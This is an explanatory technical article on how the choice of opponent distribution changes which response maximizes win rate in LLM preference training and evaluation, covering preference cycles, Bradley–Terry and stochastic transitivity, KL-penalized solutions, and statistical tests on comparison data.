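# How the choice of opponent determines which response maximizes win rate

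## Win rates, opponents and preference cycles

A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a response wins against some opponent. Researchers use win rates to train and rank large language models on tasks with no answer key, such as writing a story or giving advice, where an absolute score means little but most readers can say which of two answers they prefer. Two models' win rates are comparable only if both models faced the same opponent. Even then, a different opponent could reverse their order, putting a model that won 65% of its comparisons behind one that won 55%. This can happen when preferences do not form one consistent ranking.

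### How people and language models supply the comparisons

Each comparison behind a win rate consists of a prompt, two responses to it and a verdict. On Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and it excludes from its ranking votes by people who already knew which models they were comparing.

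A language model that takes the voter's place is called an LLM judge. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, uses one. One version of its instructions, which *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) prints in full, tells the judge to consider whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise, then pick one of five verdicts: the first answer is significantly better, slightly better, about the same, slightly worse or significantly worse. To turn verdicts into a win rate, evaluators usually count a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as one half, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) does. This scoring ignores the difference between "slightly" and "significantly".

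The order in which an LLM judge sees two responses can affect its scores. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score pairs of written pieces in both orders. It gave the first piece the higher score about 60% of the time, where an unbiased judge would do so half the time. Evaluators therefore randomize the order or run each comparison in both orders.

The usual way to train on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes it as two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, which scores each response on its own, so that the winners in the data tend to outscore the losers. Then they adjust the language model to produce responses that earn high scores. Other methods drop the reward model and train the language model directly to beat an opponent.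 Evaluators who rank models have a similar choice. They can report each model's win rate against a common opponent, or fit one score per model to all the votes at once, as Arena does.

### Preference probability and win rate

The preference probability P(y beats z) is the chance that the judge or population prefers response y to response z for a given prompt. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest thinking of it as the chance that a randomly chosen person would pick y over z. Because P(y beats z) + P(z beats y) = 1, every response scores 0.5 against itself.

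A policy is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The opponent distribution is the distribution of responses that the policy has to beat. It may be a single response, one model's output, a mixture of several models or the policy itself. With π for the policy and μ for the opponent distribution, the win rate is

$$\text{WinRate}(\pi \text{ against } \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ P(y \text{ beats } z \mid x) \big]$$

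The symbol E stands for an average, here of the preference probability over prompts x, responses y drawn from the policy, and opposing responses z drawn from the opponent distribution. If the opponent gives one answer three quarters of the time and another the rest, and a response beats the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4, that response's win rate is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

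In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) proved that only a win rate meets two requirements they set for a score that respects comparison data. First, for a single prompt, response and opposing response, the score must rise with the preference probability. Second, the score for a mixture of prompts, responses or opponents must equal the same mixture of the separate scores, so that each comparison counts in proportion to how often it would occur. Their result allows an increasing function to be applied to each preference probability before averaging. It does not determine which opponent to use, so the evaluator has to choose one, along with the prompts.

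The best response to an opponent distribution is the response or policy with the highest win rate against it.

### Preference cycles and the running example

In this example, one prompt has three candidate responses, A, B and C. Each cell in the table gives the probability that the response on the left beats the response at the top.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
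| **B** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **C** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the top row, A ties with itself, beats B 70% of the time, and beats C 40% of the time, so C beats A 60% of the time. B beats C 90% of the time. These preferences form a cycle because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each more than half the time. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, which is a response that beats every other response more than half the time.

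Preference cycles can arise even when each annotator's preferences are consistent. Pásztor and colleagues use the Condorcet paradox as an example. A third of the annotators rank the responses A, B, C; a third rank them B, C, A; and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

However, no such population could produce the table above. At most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true in a single ranking, so for any mix of consistent people the three probabilities sum to at most 2, but in the table they sum to 2.2. If each judge gave one fixed answer per pair, at least a fifth of the judges would have to have cyclic preferences.

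LLM judges seem capable of preference cycles. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for every pairing of seven kinds of violation, and read the choice probabilities from the models' first output token. They ran 12 sets of pairings per model. The majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets and contained cycles in the other 24. The choice probabilities in only 13 sets could have come from any mix of consistent rankings. These results show that an LLM's pairwise choices need not follow a ranking, but the counts are a poor guide to how often cycles occur when a judge compares ordinary chatbot answers, because seven items give many chances for inconsistency and the models answered without reasoning first.

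Avoiding cycles is a fairly weak form of consistency. Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter, requiring that if A beats B at least half the time, A does at least as well as B against every third response. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, express this through a ranking, in which the higher of two items must do at least as well as the lower against everything else. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies an equivalent version to chatbots, in which if i beats j and j beats k, each at least half the time, then i must beat k with at least the larger of those two probabilities. The running example violates this condition because A beats B but beats C with probability only 0.4, while B beats C with probability 0.9. Raising P(A beats C) to 0.7 would break the cycle and make A a Condorcet winner,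 but the condition would still fail because B would still do better against C.

The Bradley–Terry model is stricter again. It gives each response one score s, and the preference probability depends only on the difference of scores:

$$P(y \text{ beats } z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_y - s_z)}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model determines how often one response beats another, as well as their order. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, so under the model A must beat C with probability of about 0.778. Arena's ranking and most reward models use Bradley–Terry.

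Every Bradley–Terry table satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but many preferences that satisfy it do not fit a Bradley–Terry model. Shah and colleagues imagine car buyers who always take the more economical car when the gap in fuel economy is large, and otherwise decide mostly on comfort. These buyers' choices can satisfy strong stochastic transitivity even though no single score per car reproduces them. Shah and colleagues also quote an experimental study of human choice that rejected all the single-score models it tested, while strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". So evidence against Bradley–Terry is not by itself evidence of cycles.

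### Where the opponent comes from

In practice the opponent often arrives with the method, and nobody chooses it separately. It usually comes from one of these places:

- The models that generated the preference data. Somebody decides which models write the paired responses, and Zhang and Ranganath note that in open datasets both responses often come from the same model.
- A stored reference response. A developer can save an answer to each prompt before training and compare every new response with it. A frozen model does the same job: Zhang and Ranganath's own experiments set each new response against one from the original, untrained-on-preferences model. Either way the opponent stays the same throughout training, which makes it a fixed reference.
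- A leaderboard baseline. Arena-Hard and a similar benchmark, AlpacaEval, compare all models with one baseline model.
- The latest policy. In self-play the model trains against its current or a recent version of itself, so the opponent improves along with it. Munos and colleagues use a variant in which the opponent blends the current policy with the initial one.
- Other samples in the same training batch. Jia and colleagues have the model write a group of responses to each prompt, pick one at random and compare the whole group with it.

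The number of verdicts required explains some of these choices. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. Comparing every pair of models took 173,250 verdicts from each judge, against 16,500 for a single baseline. A baseline is easy to spot in published results because its score is set by convention rather than measured. For example, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reprints Arena-Hard-v2 results for hard prompts in which the baseline, o3-mini, has exactly 50.0% with a margin of error of zero.

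The same arithmetic applies inside a training batch. Comparing all pairs among 16 responses takes 120 verdicts, while comparing one response with each of the others takes 15. *Open Rubric System* (2026) gives this saving as the reason for using a single random opponent. Batches also allow finer control over which responses are compared. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding agent makes several attempts at a task, and the judge compares failed attempts only with other failed attempts and successful ones only with other successful ones. A failed attempt can therefore earn credit for being the best of the failed ones.

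The opponent's role is hardest to see in ordinary RLHF, because a reward model scores one response at a time. Munos and colleagues point out that the scores still depend on which responses appear in the training data. In the example with three equal groups of annotators, suppose the dataset compares A with B and B with C, but never A with C. As Pásztor and colleagues observe, the fitted reward model then ranks A first, B second and C third. A ranks first because the dataset compares it only with B. The scores imply that A would beat C 80% of the time, but A actually loses to C two times in three.

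### Two meanings of "reference policy"

Papers often use the words "reference policy" for something that is not an opponent. Most training methods subtract a penalty when the policy moves too far from some earlier model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty is typically the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the earlier model is the KL anchor. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method that trains against a fixed opponent, shows the two side by side. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, write its objective as

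$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y')\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here μ is the opponent, π_ref is the KL anchor, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The choice of μ affects which responses win, while the choice of π_ref affects only the policy's penalty for reaching a given response and leaves all preference probabilities and win rates unchanged.

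The KL anchor can also determine where training ends. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) reports an experiment on a game with many equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither player can improve on alone. The policy started near one equilibrium with its KL anchor at another, and across 20 runs it settled at the anchor. It did the same when the two positions were swapped. Self-play supplied the opponent throughout, so the result came from the anchor and not from a new opponent.

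The words "anchor" and "reference" can each mean either the opponent or the policy that a KL penalty keeps the model close to. Zhang and Ranganath call the opponent the "anchor", as do Don-Yehiya and colleagues, and in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments the original model is both the opponent and the KL anchor. Jia and colleagues call their randomly picked opponent a "temporary reference", although the algorithm they build on already has a "reference model", which is a KL anchor. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025), two policies are trained to beat each other while staying close to the same reference policy, which is not an opponent. Readers can tell which meaning a method uses by checking whether the "reference" appears in the preference probability, as an opponent does, or in the penalty.

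If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the choice of opponent doesn't change the ranking of responses. Zhang and Ranganath proved that the same policy then has the highest win rate against every opponent distribution, provided there is no KL penalty. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, they note, different opponents generally have different best responses, as in the running example. A developer who replaces a stored response with the latest policy as the opponent, or a leaderboard that changes its baseline, may therefore change which response is best.

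## Calculating which response wins most often against a given opponent

To find the best response to an opponent, an evaluator calculates each candidate's win rate against that opponent and picks the candidate with the highest rate. The calculation needs only the preference probabilities and the weight the opponent puts on each of its responses. The evaluator can use the same numbers to find how far the opponent would have to change before a different response came first. For some tables of preferences, no change to the opponent would put a different response first.

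### Win rates average over the opponent's responses

For a single prompt, let μ(z) be the probability that the opponent gives response z. The win-rate formula then reduces, for a response y, to

$$w_\mu(y) = \sum_{z} \mu(z)\, P(y \text{ beats } z)$$

This is a weighted average, so it is linear in the opponent distribution. If the opponent behaves like μ₁ with probability t and like μ₀ otherwise, then

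$$w_t(y) = (1-t)\, w_{\mu_0}(y) + t\, w_{\mu_1}(y)$$

When the opponent is a mixture of two others, each response's win rate changes linearly with the mixing weight t. An evaluator who has measured win rates against the two opponents separately can therefore calculate them for every mixture without collecting more verdicts. A response that is best against both opponents is also best against every mixture of them.

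If y is ahead of z against the first opponent and behind it against the second, their lines cross once. Suppose y leads by g₀ against μ₀ and trails by g₁ against μ₁. The two responses tie when

$$t^{*} = \frac{g_0}{g_0 + g_1}$$

If a response leads narrowly against one opponent but trails widely against another, mixing in a small share of the second opponent is enough to erase its lead. A third response can also be best against some mixtures of the two opponents without being best against either one alone. For example, if one response scores 0.9 and 0.1 against the two opponents, another scores 0.1 and 0.9, and a third scores 0.6 against both, the third is best against an even mixture, where it scores 0.6 and the others score 0.5.

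Win rate is also linear in the policy. A policy's win rate is the average of the win rates of the responses it gives, so it can't exceed that of the best single response. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) uses this fact to measure how badly a policy can be beaten, considering only opponents that always give one response. Varying the response to a known opponent can't raise the win rate above that of the best response, though mixing responses tied for best doesn't lower it.

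All of this applies to one prompt at a time, and a policy can answer each prompt differently. But someone choosing between finished models has to average over the prompts first and then treat each model as a single response.

### Solving the running example

In the running example, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the win rates against four opponents are:

| Opponent | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Best response |
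|---|---|---|---|---|
| always A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | C |
| always B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | A |
| always C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | B |
| A, B and C equally often | 0.533 | 0.567 | 0.4 | B |

Each response is best against one of the others, so repeatedly replacing the opponent with its best response would lead from A to C to B and back to A. B has the highest win rate against the uniform mixture, even though it loses to A 70% of the time, because it beats C 90% of the time.

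Now let the opponent give C with probability t and A otherwise. The three win rates are

- A: 0.5 − 0.1t
- B: 0.3 + 0.6t
- C: 0.6 − 0.1t

C's win rate is always 0.1 higher than A's, so A is never the best response. C leads B by 0.3 when the opponent always gives A, and trails B by 0.4 when the opponent always gives C. The best response switches from C to B when the fraction of the time the opponent gives C reaches t = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4) = 3/7, or about 43%. At that point, B and C both win 55.7% of the time.

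For other mixtures it helps to write out the gap between two responses in full:

$$w_\mu(y) - w_\mu(z) = \big(\mu(y)+\mu(z)\big)\big(P(y \text{ beats } z) - \tfrac12\big) + \sum_{v \neq y,z} \mu(v)\big(P(y \text{ beats } v) - P(z \text{ beats } v)\big)$$

The first term covers the cases where the opponent gives y or z. In both cases, y's win rate exceeds z's by the same amount, which is y's probability of beating z minus 0.5. The second term covers the opponent's other possible responses.

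With only three responses, the gap in win rate between any two depends on how often the opponent gives the third. In the running example, A has a higher win rate than B if the opponent gives C less than 2/7 of the time. B is ahead of C if the opponent gives A less than 4/7 of the time, and C is ahead of A if the opponent gives B less than 1/7 of the time. A small change near one of these thresholds can change which response is best. For example, C is best against an opponent that gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, but A is best if those rates are 80% and 20%.

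An opponent that gives A 4/7 of the time, B 1/7 and C 2/7 is at all three thresholds, so every response has a win rate of exactly 0.5 against it. This mixture is the example's equilibrium policy.

### A Condorcet winner can come second without a cycle

The best response can depend on the opponent even when there is no cycle. Suppose a strong response A, a close rival B and a weak response D have P(A beats B) = 0.55, P(A beats D) = 0.6 and P(B beats D) = 0.95. A beats both B and D, which makes it the Condorcet winner, and B beats D, so there is no cycle. But B beats D more often than A does. This could happen if A is a careful answer that some readers find dry, and B is a more conventional answer that nearly everyone prefers to a bad one.

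Against an opponent that always gives B, A wins 55% of the time and B wins 50%. Against one that always gives D, A wins 60% and B wins 95%. If the opponent mixes B and D, B has the higher win rate once D makes up more than 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35) = 1/8 of the mix. The threshold stays at 1/8 if the opponent also gives A some of the time, because the gap between A's and B's win rates depends only on D's share. Against an opponent that gives A, B and D equally often, B wins 63.3% of the time and A wins 55%.

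*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) describes how a Condorcet winner may beat every other response narrowly, while a second response loses narrowly to it but beats the rest by wide margins. The second response then has the higher average win rate against all the other candidates, which voting theory calls the Borda score.

Evaluators can't avoid the problem by choosing a balanced opponent in advance. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that for any opponent distribution that gives every response some weight, there are preferences under which the Condorcet winner doesn't have the highest win rate. Their counterexample has three responses and no cycle. They also constructed a consistent ordering of K responses in which the choice of opponent can move the Condorcet winner to any position in the win-rate ranking except last.

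They also proved that every Condorcet winner comes first against some opponent. The simplest such opponent nearly always gives the Condorcet winner, since that response scores 0.5 against itself and all the others score less. This is of limited use to an evaluator who doesn't yet know which response is the Condorcet winner. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences first and then choosing the opponent.

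How easily another response can overtake a Condorcet winner depends on the winner's margin over the runner-up. In an example from *Carrot and Stick* (2024), a study of how to elicit honest comparisons, the first item beats the second 90% of the time, the second beats the third 90% of the time, and the first beats the third only 60% of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the first item's win rate is 0.4 higher than the second's against either of those two items and 0.3 lower against the third. The second item therefore has the higher win rate only when the third makes up more than 4/7 of the opponent's responses.

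Intermediate conditions on preferences don't rule out these reversals either. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of how people choose at random, defines weak, moderate and strong forms of stochastic transitivity. Suppose A beats B and B beats D, each at least half the time. The weak form requires only that A beat D at least half the time. The moderate form, as usually defined, requires A to beat D with at least the smaller of the other two probabilities. The example with D satisfies the moderate form, since 0.6 is above 0.55, but fails the strong form, which would require A to beat D with probability at least 0.95.

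#### Reward models follow the win rate against their data

Munos and colleagues proved that a reward model's scores can reflect win rates against a specific opponent, the distribution its training responses came from. If both responses in each training pair are drawn independently from that distribution and there is unlimited data, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts each response's average win rate against the distribution exactly, though it may get individual preference probabilities wrong.

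Under the Bradley–Terry model, a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The fitted scores must therefore rank responses by their true win rates against the training distribution. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) concludes that as the KL penalty weakens, RLHF moves all of the policy's probability to the response with the highest true win rate against that distribution.

In the example with D, if D makes up more than an eighth of the responses in the training data, the reward model will score B above A, even though readers shown both prefer A. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives another case, in which a fully optimized RLHF model always picks the response with the best average ranking and never the Condorcet winner.

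Munos and colleagues' result doesn't cover datasets whose developers choose the pairs some other way, such as the earlier example with no comparisons between A and C.

### When one response is best against every opponent

If preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the ranking of responses by win rate does not depend on the opponent. The proof uses only the preference table, which has one row for each response and one column for each opposing response.

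1. Take any two responses. One of them beats the other at least half the time. Call it y and the other z.
2. By strong stochastic transitivity, y does at least as well as z against every third response.
3. Against y itself, y scores 0.5 and z scores at most 0.5. Against z, y scores at least 0.5 and z scores 0.5. So y's row is at least as high as z's in every column.
4. Since this works for any pair, the rows can be put in order, and the top row is at least as high as all the others in every column.
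5. A win rate multiplies each column by a weight that is never negative and adds up the results. The top response therefore has the highest win rate whatever the weights, possibly tied with others.

Chen and colleagues proved the same for the whole ranking, so every response keeps its place against every opponent, apart from ties. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* proves the special case of a uniform opponent, showing that a Condorcet winner also has the best Borda score.

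If the condition fails for some pair of responses, then, leaving aside exact ties, some opponent reverses their ranking by win rate. Suppose y beats z more than half the time, but z beats v more often than y does. Then y has the higher win rate against an opponent that always gives z, and z does against an opponent that always gives v.

But such a reversal needn't affect first place. If one response beats every other 95% of the time, and no other response beats any opponent more than 90% of the time, the first is the best choice against every opponent, even if the others beat one another in a cycle. An evaluator who cares only about the winner can therefore check that the winner's entry in each column is at least as high as every other entry, which is a weaker condition than strong stochastic transitivity.

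Under Bradley–Terry, raising a response's score raises its probability of being preferred over any other response, so the highest-scoring response has the highest win probability against every opponent. Zhang and Ranganath's Proposition 4.1 establishes this result and extends it to evaluations that apply a strictly increasing function to each preference probability before averaging. For any such function and any opponent, the optimal policies are those that give only top-scoring responses.

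The formal statement requires that scores be finite and that the model in training be able to represent every optimal policy. The second condition is a strong assumption for a language model. The model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change that improves one answer may make others worse.

### Restricting the policy can make the opponent matter again

Munos and colleagues constructed an example in which preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly, but when the choice of policies is restricted, the one with the highest average reward isn't the one that wins most often. The three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, have scores 0, log 9 ≈ 2.20 and log 2 ≈ 0.69. So y₂ beats y₁ with probability 9/10 and y₃ with probability 9/11, and y₃ beats y₁ with probability 2/3. Without the restriction, always giving y₂ maximizes both reward and win rate.

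Now suppose the only policies allowed are those that give y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. Every such policy is a blend of two extremes. One, the mixed policy, gives y₁ two thirds of the time and y₂ one third. The other always gives y₃. The mixed policy has the higher average reward, at (log 9)/3 ≈ 0.73 against 0.69. But y₃ beats it with probability

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{11} = \tfrac{50}{99} \approx 0.505$$

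The two measures give different results because reward reflects the full size of y₂'s advantage, whereas a win rate cannot exceed 1. Occasionally giving an excellent response raises average reward more than it raises the number of wins.

Munos and colleagues use the example to contrast reward with win rate. Their preference table also shows how far the opponent matters:

| Opponent | Win rate of the mixed policy | Win rate of always giving y₃ |
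|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| y₂ | 0.233 | 0.182 |
| y₃ | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| the mixed policy | 0.500 | 0.505 |

If the opponent has to obey the same restriction, y₃ leads the mixed policy by the same amount whichever opponent is chosen. Every such opponent is a blend of the two extremes, and y₃ leads by exactly 1/198, about half a percentage point, against both extremes and therefore, by linearity, against every blend. An opponent outside the restricted set can reverse the result. Against an opponent that always gives y₂, the mixed policy leads by about five percentage points. Against one that gives y₂ some of the time and y₃ otherwise, the mixed policy leads if y₂ appears more than 5/56 of the time, or about 9%.

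A leaderboard baseline or a stored reference response is often an opponent of this sort, because it may come from a stronger model whose answers the model in training can't reproduce. A good Bradley–Terry fit then guarantees that the opponent doesn't affect the order of single responses, but the order of two imperfect policies can still depend on the opponent. The half-point lead against opponents in the set is tiny, and the example was built to prove that a disagreement is possible, so it doesn't show how large such disagreements are in real training.

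Munos and colleagues point out that a strong KL penalty can have nearly the same effect as an absolute limit, by penalizing changes to the balance between y₁ and y₂.

### The best response under a KL penalty

When training subtracts a KL penalty from the win rate, as in the IPO objective in the previous section, the solution is a distribution over responses and not a single winner. For one prompt, with opponent μ, KL anchor π_ref and penalty strength τ, it is

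$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(w_\mu(y)/\tau\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, \exp\!\big(w_\mu(z)/\tau\big)$$

Zhang and Ranganath derive it by rearranging the objective. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

$$\tau \log Z - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*. Chen and colleagues give the same solution for IPO, with the distribution that generated the training pairs as the opponent. Zhang and Ranganath use β for the penalty strength, written τ here, while Chen and colleagues use β for 1/τ.

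Suppose τ = 0.1 and the anchor gives A, B and C equal probability. The running example then has these solutions:

| Opponent | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| always C | 1% | 98% | 2% |
| always A | 26% | 4% | 71% |

Rows may not sum to 100% because of rounding. The penalty does not change which response is most likely, but the policy is much more concentrated against C than against A. B leads the next response by 0.4 when the opponent is C, while C leads by only 0.1 when the opponent is A.

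The formula is easiest to use as a comparison of two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi^{*}(z)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{w_\mu(y) - w_\mu(z)}{\tau}\right)$$

If one response's win rate is τ higher than another's, its odds over the other are multiplied by e, or about 2.7. The penalty also makes the switch at t = 3/7 gradual instead of sudden. At t = 3/7, the policy gives B and C 42% of the time each, and A 16%. Each time the opponent's share of C rises by another 10 percentage points, the odds of B over C roughly double.

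With an uneven anchor, the response with the highest win rate may not be the one the policy gives most often. Against opponent C, B's lead of 0.4 over C multiplies B's odds relative to C by e⁴, or about 55. If the anchor gives C a hundred times as often as B, the trained policy will still give C almost twice as often as B.

With the penalty, the choice of opponent affects the solution even under Bradley–Terry. Changing the opponent can't reorder the win rates, but it changes the gaps between them, and the solution depends on those gaps. With the three responses from Munos and colleagues, no restriction on the policy, a uniform anchor and τ = 0.1, the policy gives y₂ 90% of the time when trained against y₁, 94% against y₂ and 95% against y₃. If the opponent is so weak that every candidate almost always beats it, the gaps nearly vanish and the policy stays close to its anchor.

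Chen and colleagues studied pairs of responses where one's advantage over the other is concentrated in comparisons with high-ranked responses. They found that if preferences also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, shifting the opponent's weight toward those high-ranked responses always widens the gap between the pair's win rates. A stronger opponent then produces a policy with less varied answers, but the responses still rank in the same order by win rate.

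## Testing whether the opponent matters in your preference data

Before choosing a baseline or training anything, an evaluator can use comparison data to check whether a different opponent would change the ranking. The first test below counts cycles, and the last re-ranks the candidates against several opponents, which answers the question directly. Every test must allow for noise, because a limited number of verdicts can contain cycles even when the judge's underlying preferences have none.

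### Build a win matrix

The tests need a table like the one in the running example, filled in with estimated preference probabilities. The candidates can be responses to one prompt or models compared over many prompts. Cycles can appear at one level and not the other, so the candidates should be responses when the goal is to train a policy and models when the goal is to rank finished models.

You can't test whether the opponent matters with data from a single opponent. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) proves that its tests can't detect cyclic preferences when the compared pairs contain no closed loop, because one score per candidate then fits the data perfectly. A leaderboard that compares every model only with one baseline contains no such loop, so its results can't show whether another baseline would reorder the models.

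Comparing every pair is best, but a random sample of pairs also works. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, point out that the share of cycles among fully compared sets of three is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole table. But these sets quickly become rare as the sample shrinks. If the evaluator compares 40% of pairs, about 6% (0.4³) of the sets of three are fully compared.

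Each pair needs several verdicts, half in each order, and the evaluator should record the order and prompt wording used for each verdict. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked their models about every pair under four wordings and both orders, with randomly chosen letters as labels. They could then repeat their tests within each combination of wording and order.

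### Count cycles and compare the count with noise

For each pair, note which candidate won more often, and let sᵢ be the number of other candidates that candidate i beats. If there are no ties, the number of three-way cycles among n candidates is

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}$$

The first term counts all sets of three candidates. The second term counts the sets without a cycle, since in each of those exactly one candidate beats both of the others. In the running example, each response beats one other, so T = 1 − 0 = 1. Twenty candidates form 1,140 sets of three, of which at most 330 can be cycles. Pokharel and colleagues use a classical index, the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

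A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets of three on average. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly will also produce many cycles if the candidates are close. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, which means A beats C with probability 0.69. With one verdict per pair, the three verdicts form a cycle 22% of the time. If the first two probabilities are 0.9, the rate falls to 2%.

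The raw number of cycles is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many noise alone would produce. One way to estimate this is to fit a Bradley–Terry model to the data, then use it to simulate as many verdicts for each pair as the data contain and count the cycles, repeating the simulation and count a thousand times. If the real data contain more cycles than nearly all the simulations, noise around a single set of scores is a poor explanation.

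Pokharel and colleagues suggest also checking how the share of cyclic sets changes as candidates are added. They had three small open models decide which of two people should get priority for housing or emergency care. The share stayed about the same, whereas under a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced scores it falls towards zero. However, they varied the number of candidates by drawing random subsets, and for any judge, a random subset has the same expected share of cycles as the full set. The constant share is therefore not evidence against Bradley–Terry.

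### Look for violations of strong stochastic transitivity

Cycles are only the most visible problem. As the example of the Condorcet winner in second place showed, the opponent can matter without any cycle, so the next test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Wherever y beats z and z beats v, each at least half the time, calculate

$$\max\big(P(y \text{ beats } z),\, P(z \text{ beats } v)\big) - P(y \text{ beats } v)$$

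A positive result is a violation and equals the shortfall in y's probability of beating v. In the running example, A's shortfall against C is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The shortfall is 0.6 when starting from either B or C.

Noise creates shortfalls too. Chawla and colleagues average the shortfalls over all sets of three and compare the result with simulated data, as follows:

1. Calculate each item's average win rate against all the others.
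2. Fit a curve that predicts the preference probability from the difference between two items' average win rates. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls.
3. Simulate verdicts from the curve, with the same number per pair as in the real data, and recalculate the average shortfall. Do this 1,000 times.
4. Find the share of simulations in which the shortfall is at least as large as the real one.

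This test has two weaknesses. First, average win rate approximates an underlying score well only when the scores are fairly close together, as Chawla and colleagues' derivation assumes. When the scores are widely spread, the test may find violations where there are none. An evaluator can check for this by running the test on data simulated from a Bradley–Terry model. Second, their formula orders the items in each set by average win rate without checking which item beats which. In the running example that order is B, A, C, and the formula gives a shortfall of zero despite the cycle. The pair-by-pair version above avoids this second problem.

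### Split the matrix into scores and a cyclic part

The next test measures how much of the table a single score per candidate can explain. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) describes how to split any complete table of comparisons into differences between scores and a cyclic remainder, with no overlap between the two.

To apply this to the running example, subtract 0.5 from every cell, so that zero means an even match. Then average each row, including the zero for a response against itself. This gives scores of 0.033 for A, 0.067 for B and −0.100 for C. Finally, subtract the score differences from the table:

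| | Preference probability minus 0.5 | Score difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.200 | −0.033 | 0.233 |
| B over C | 0.400 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
| C over A | 0.100 | −0.133 | 0.233 |

The cyclic part is the same for all three pairs and larger than any of the score differences. It accounts for 78% of the table's sum of squares.

The scores are already familiar. Each is the response's win rate against an even mixture of A, B and C, minus 0.5. For any other opponent μ, writing s for the scores and c for the cyclic part, the gap between two responses is

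$$w_\mu(y) - w_\mu(z) = s_y - s_z + \sum_v \mu(v)\,\big(c(y,v) - c(z,v)\big)$$

The difference between two candidates' scores is the same against every opponent, so only the cyclic part can make the opponent matter. B's score is 0.033 higher than A's. Against C, the cyclic part adds 0.467 to B's lead, and against A it subtracts 0.233, which puts B behind. If the difference between two candidates' scores is larger than the most the cyclic part can subtract, no opponent can reverse their order. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (Klimenko, 2015) proves that the gaps between candidates are the same against every reference group only if the cyclic part is zero.

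A cyclic part doesn't always produce a cycle. Suppose, following an example from Singh and Davidov, that three candidates have scores 0.1 apart. A cyclic part of up to 0.05 preserves strong stochastic transitivity. Between 0.05 and 0.2, it violates that condition without creating a cycle. Above 0.2, the third candidate beats the first, which completes a cycle.

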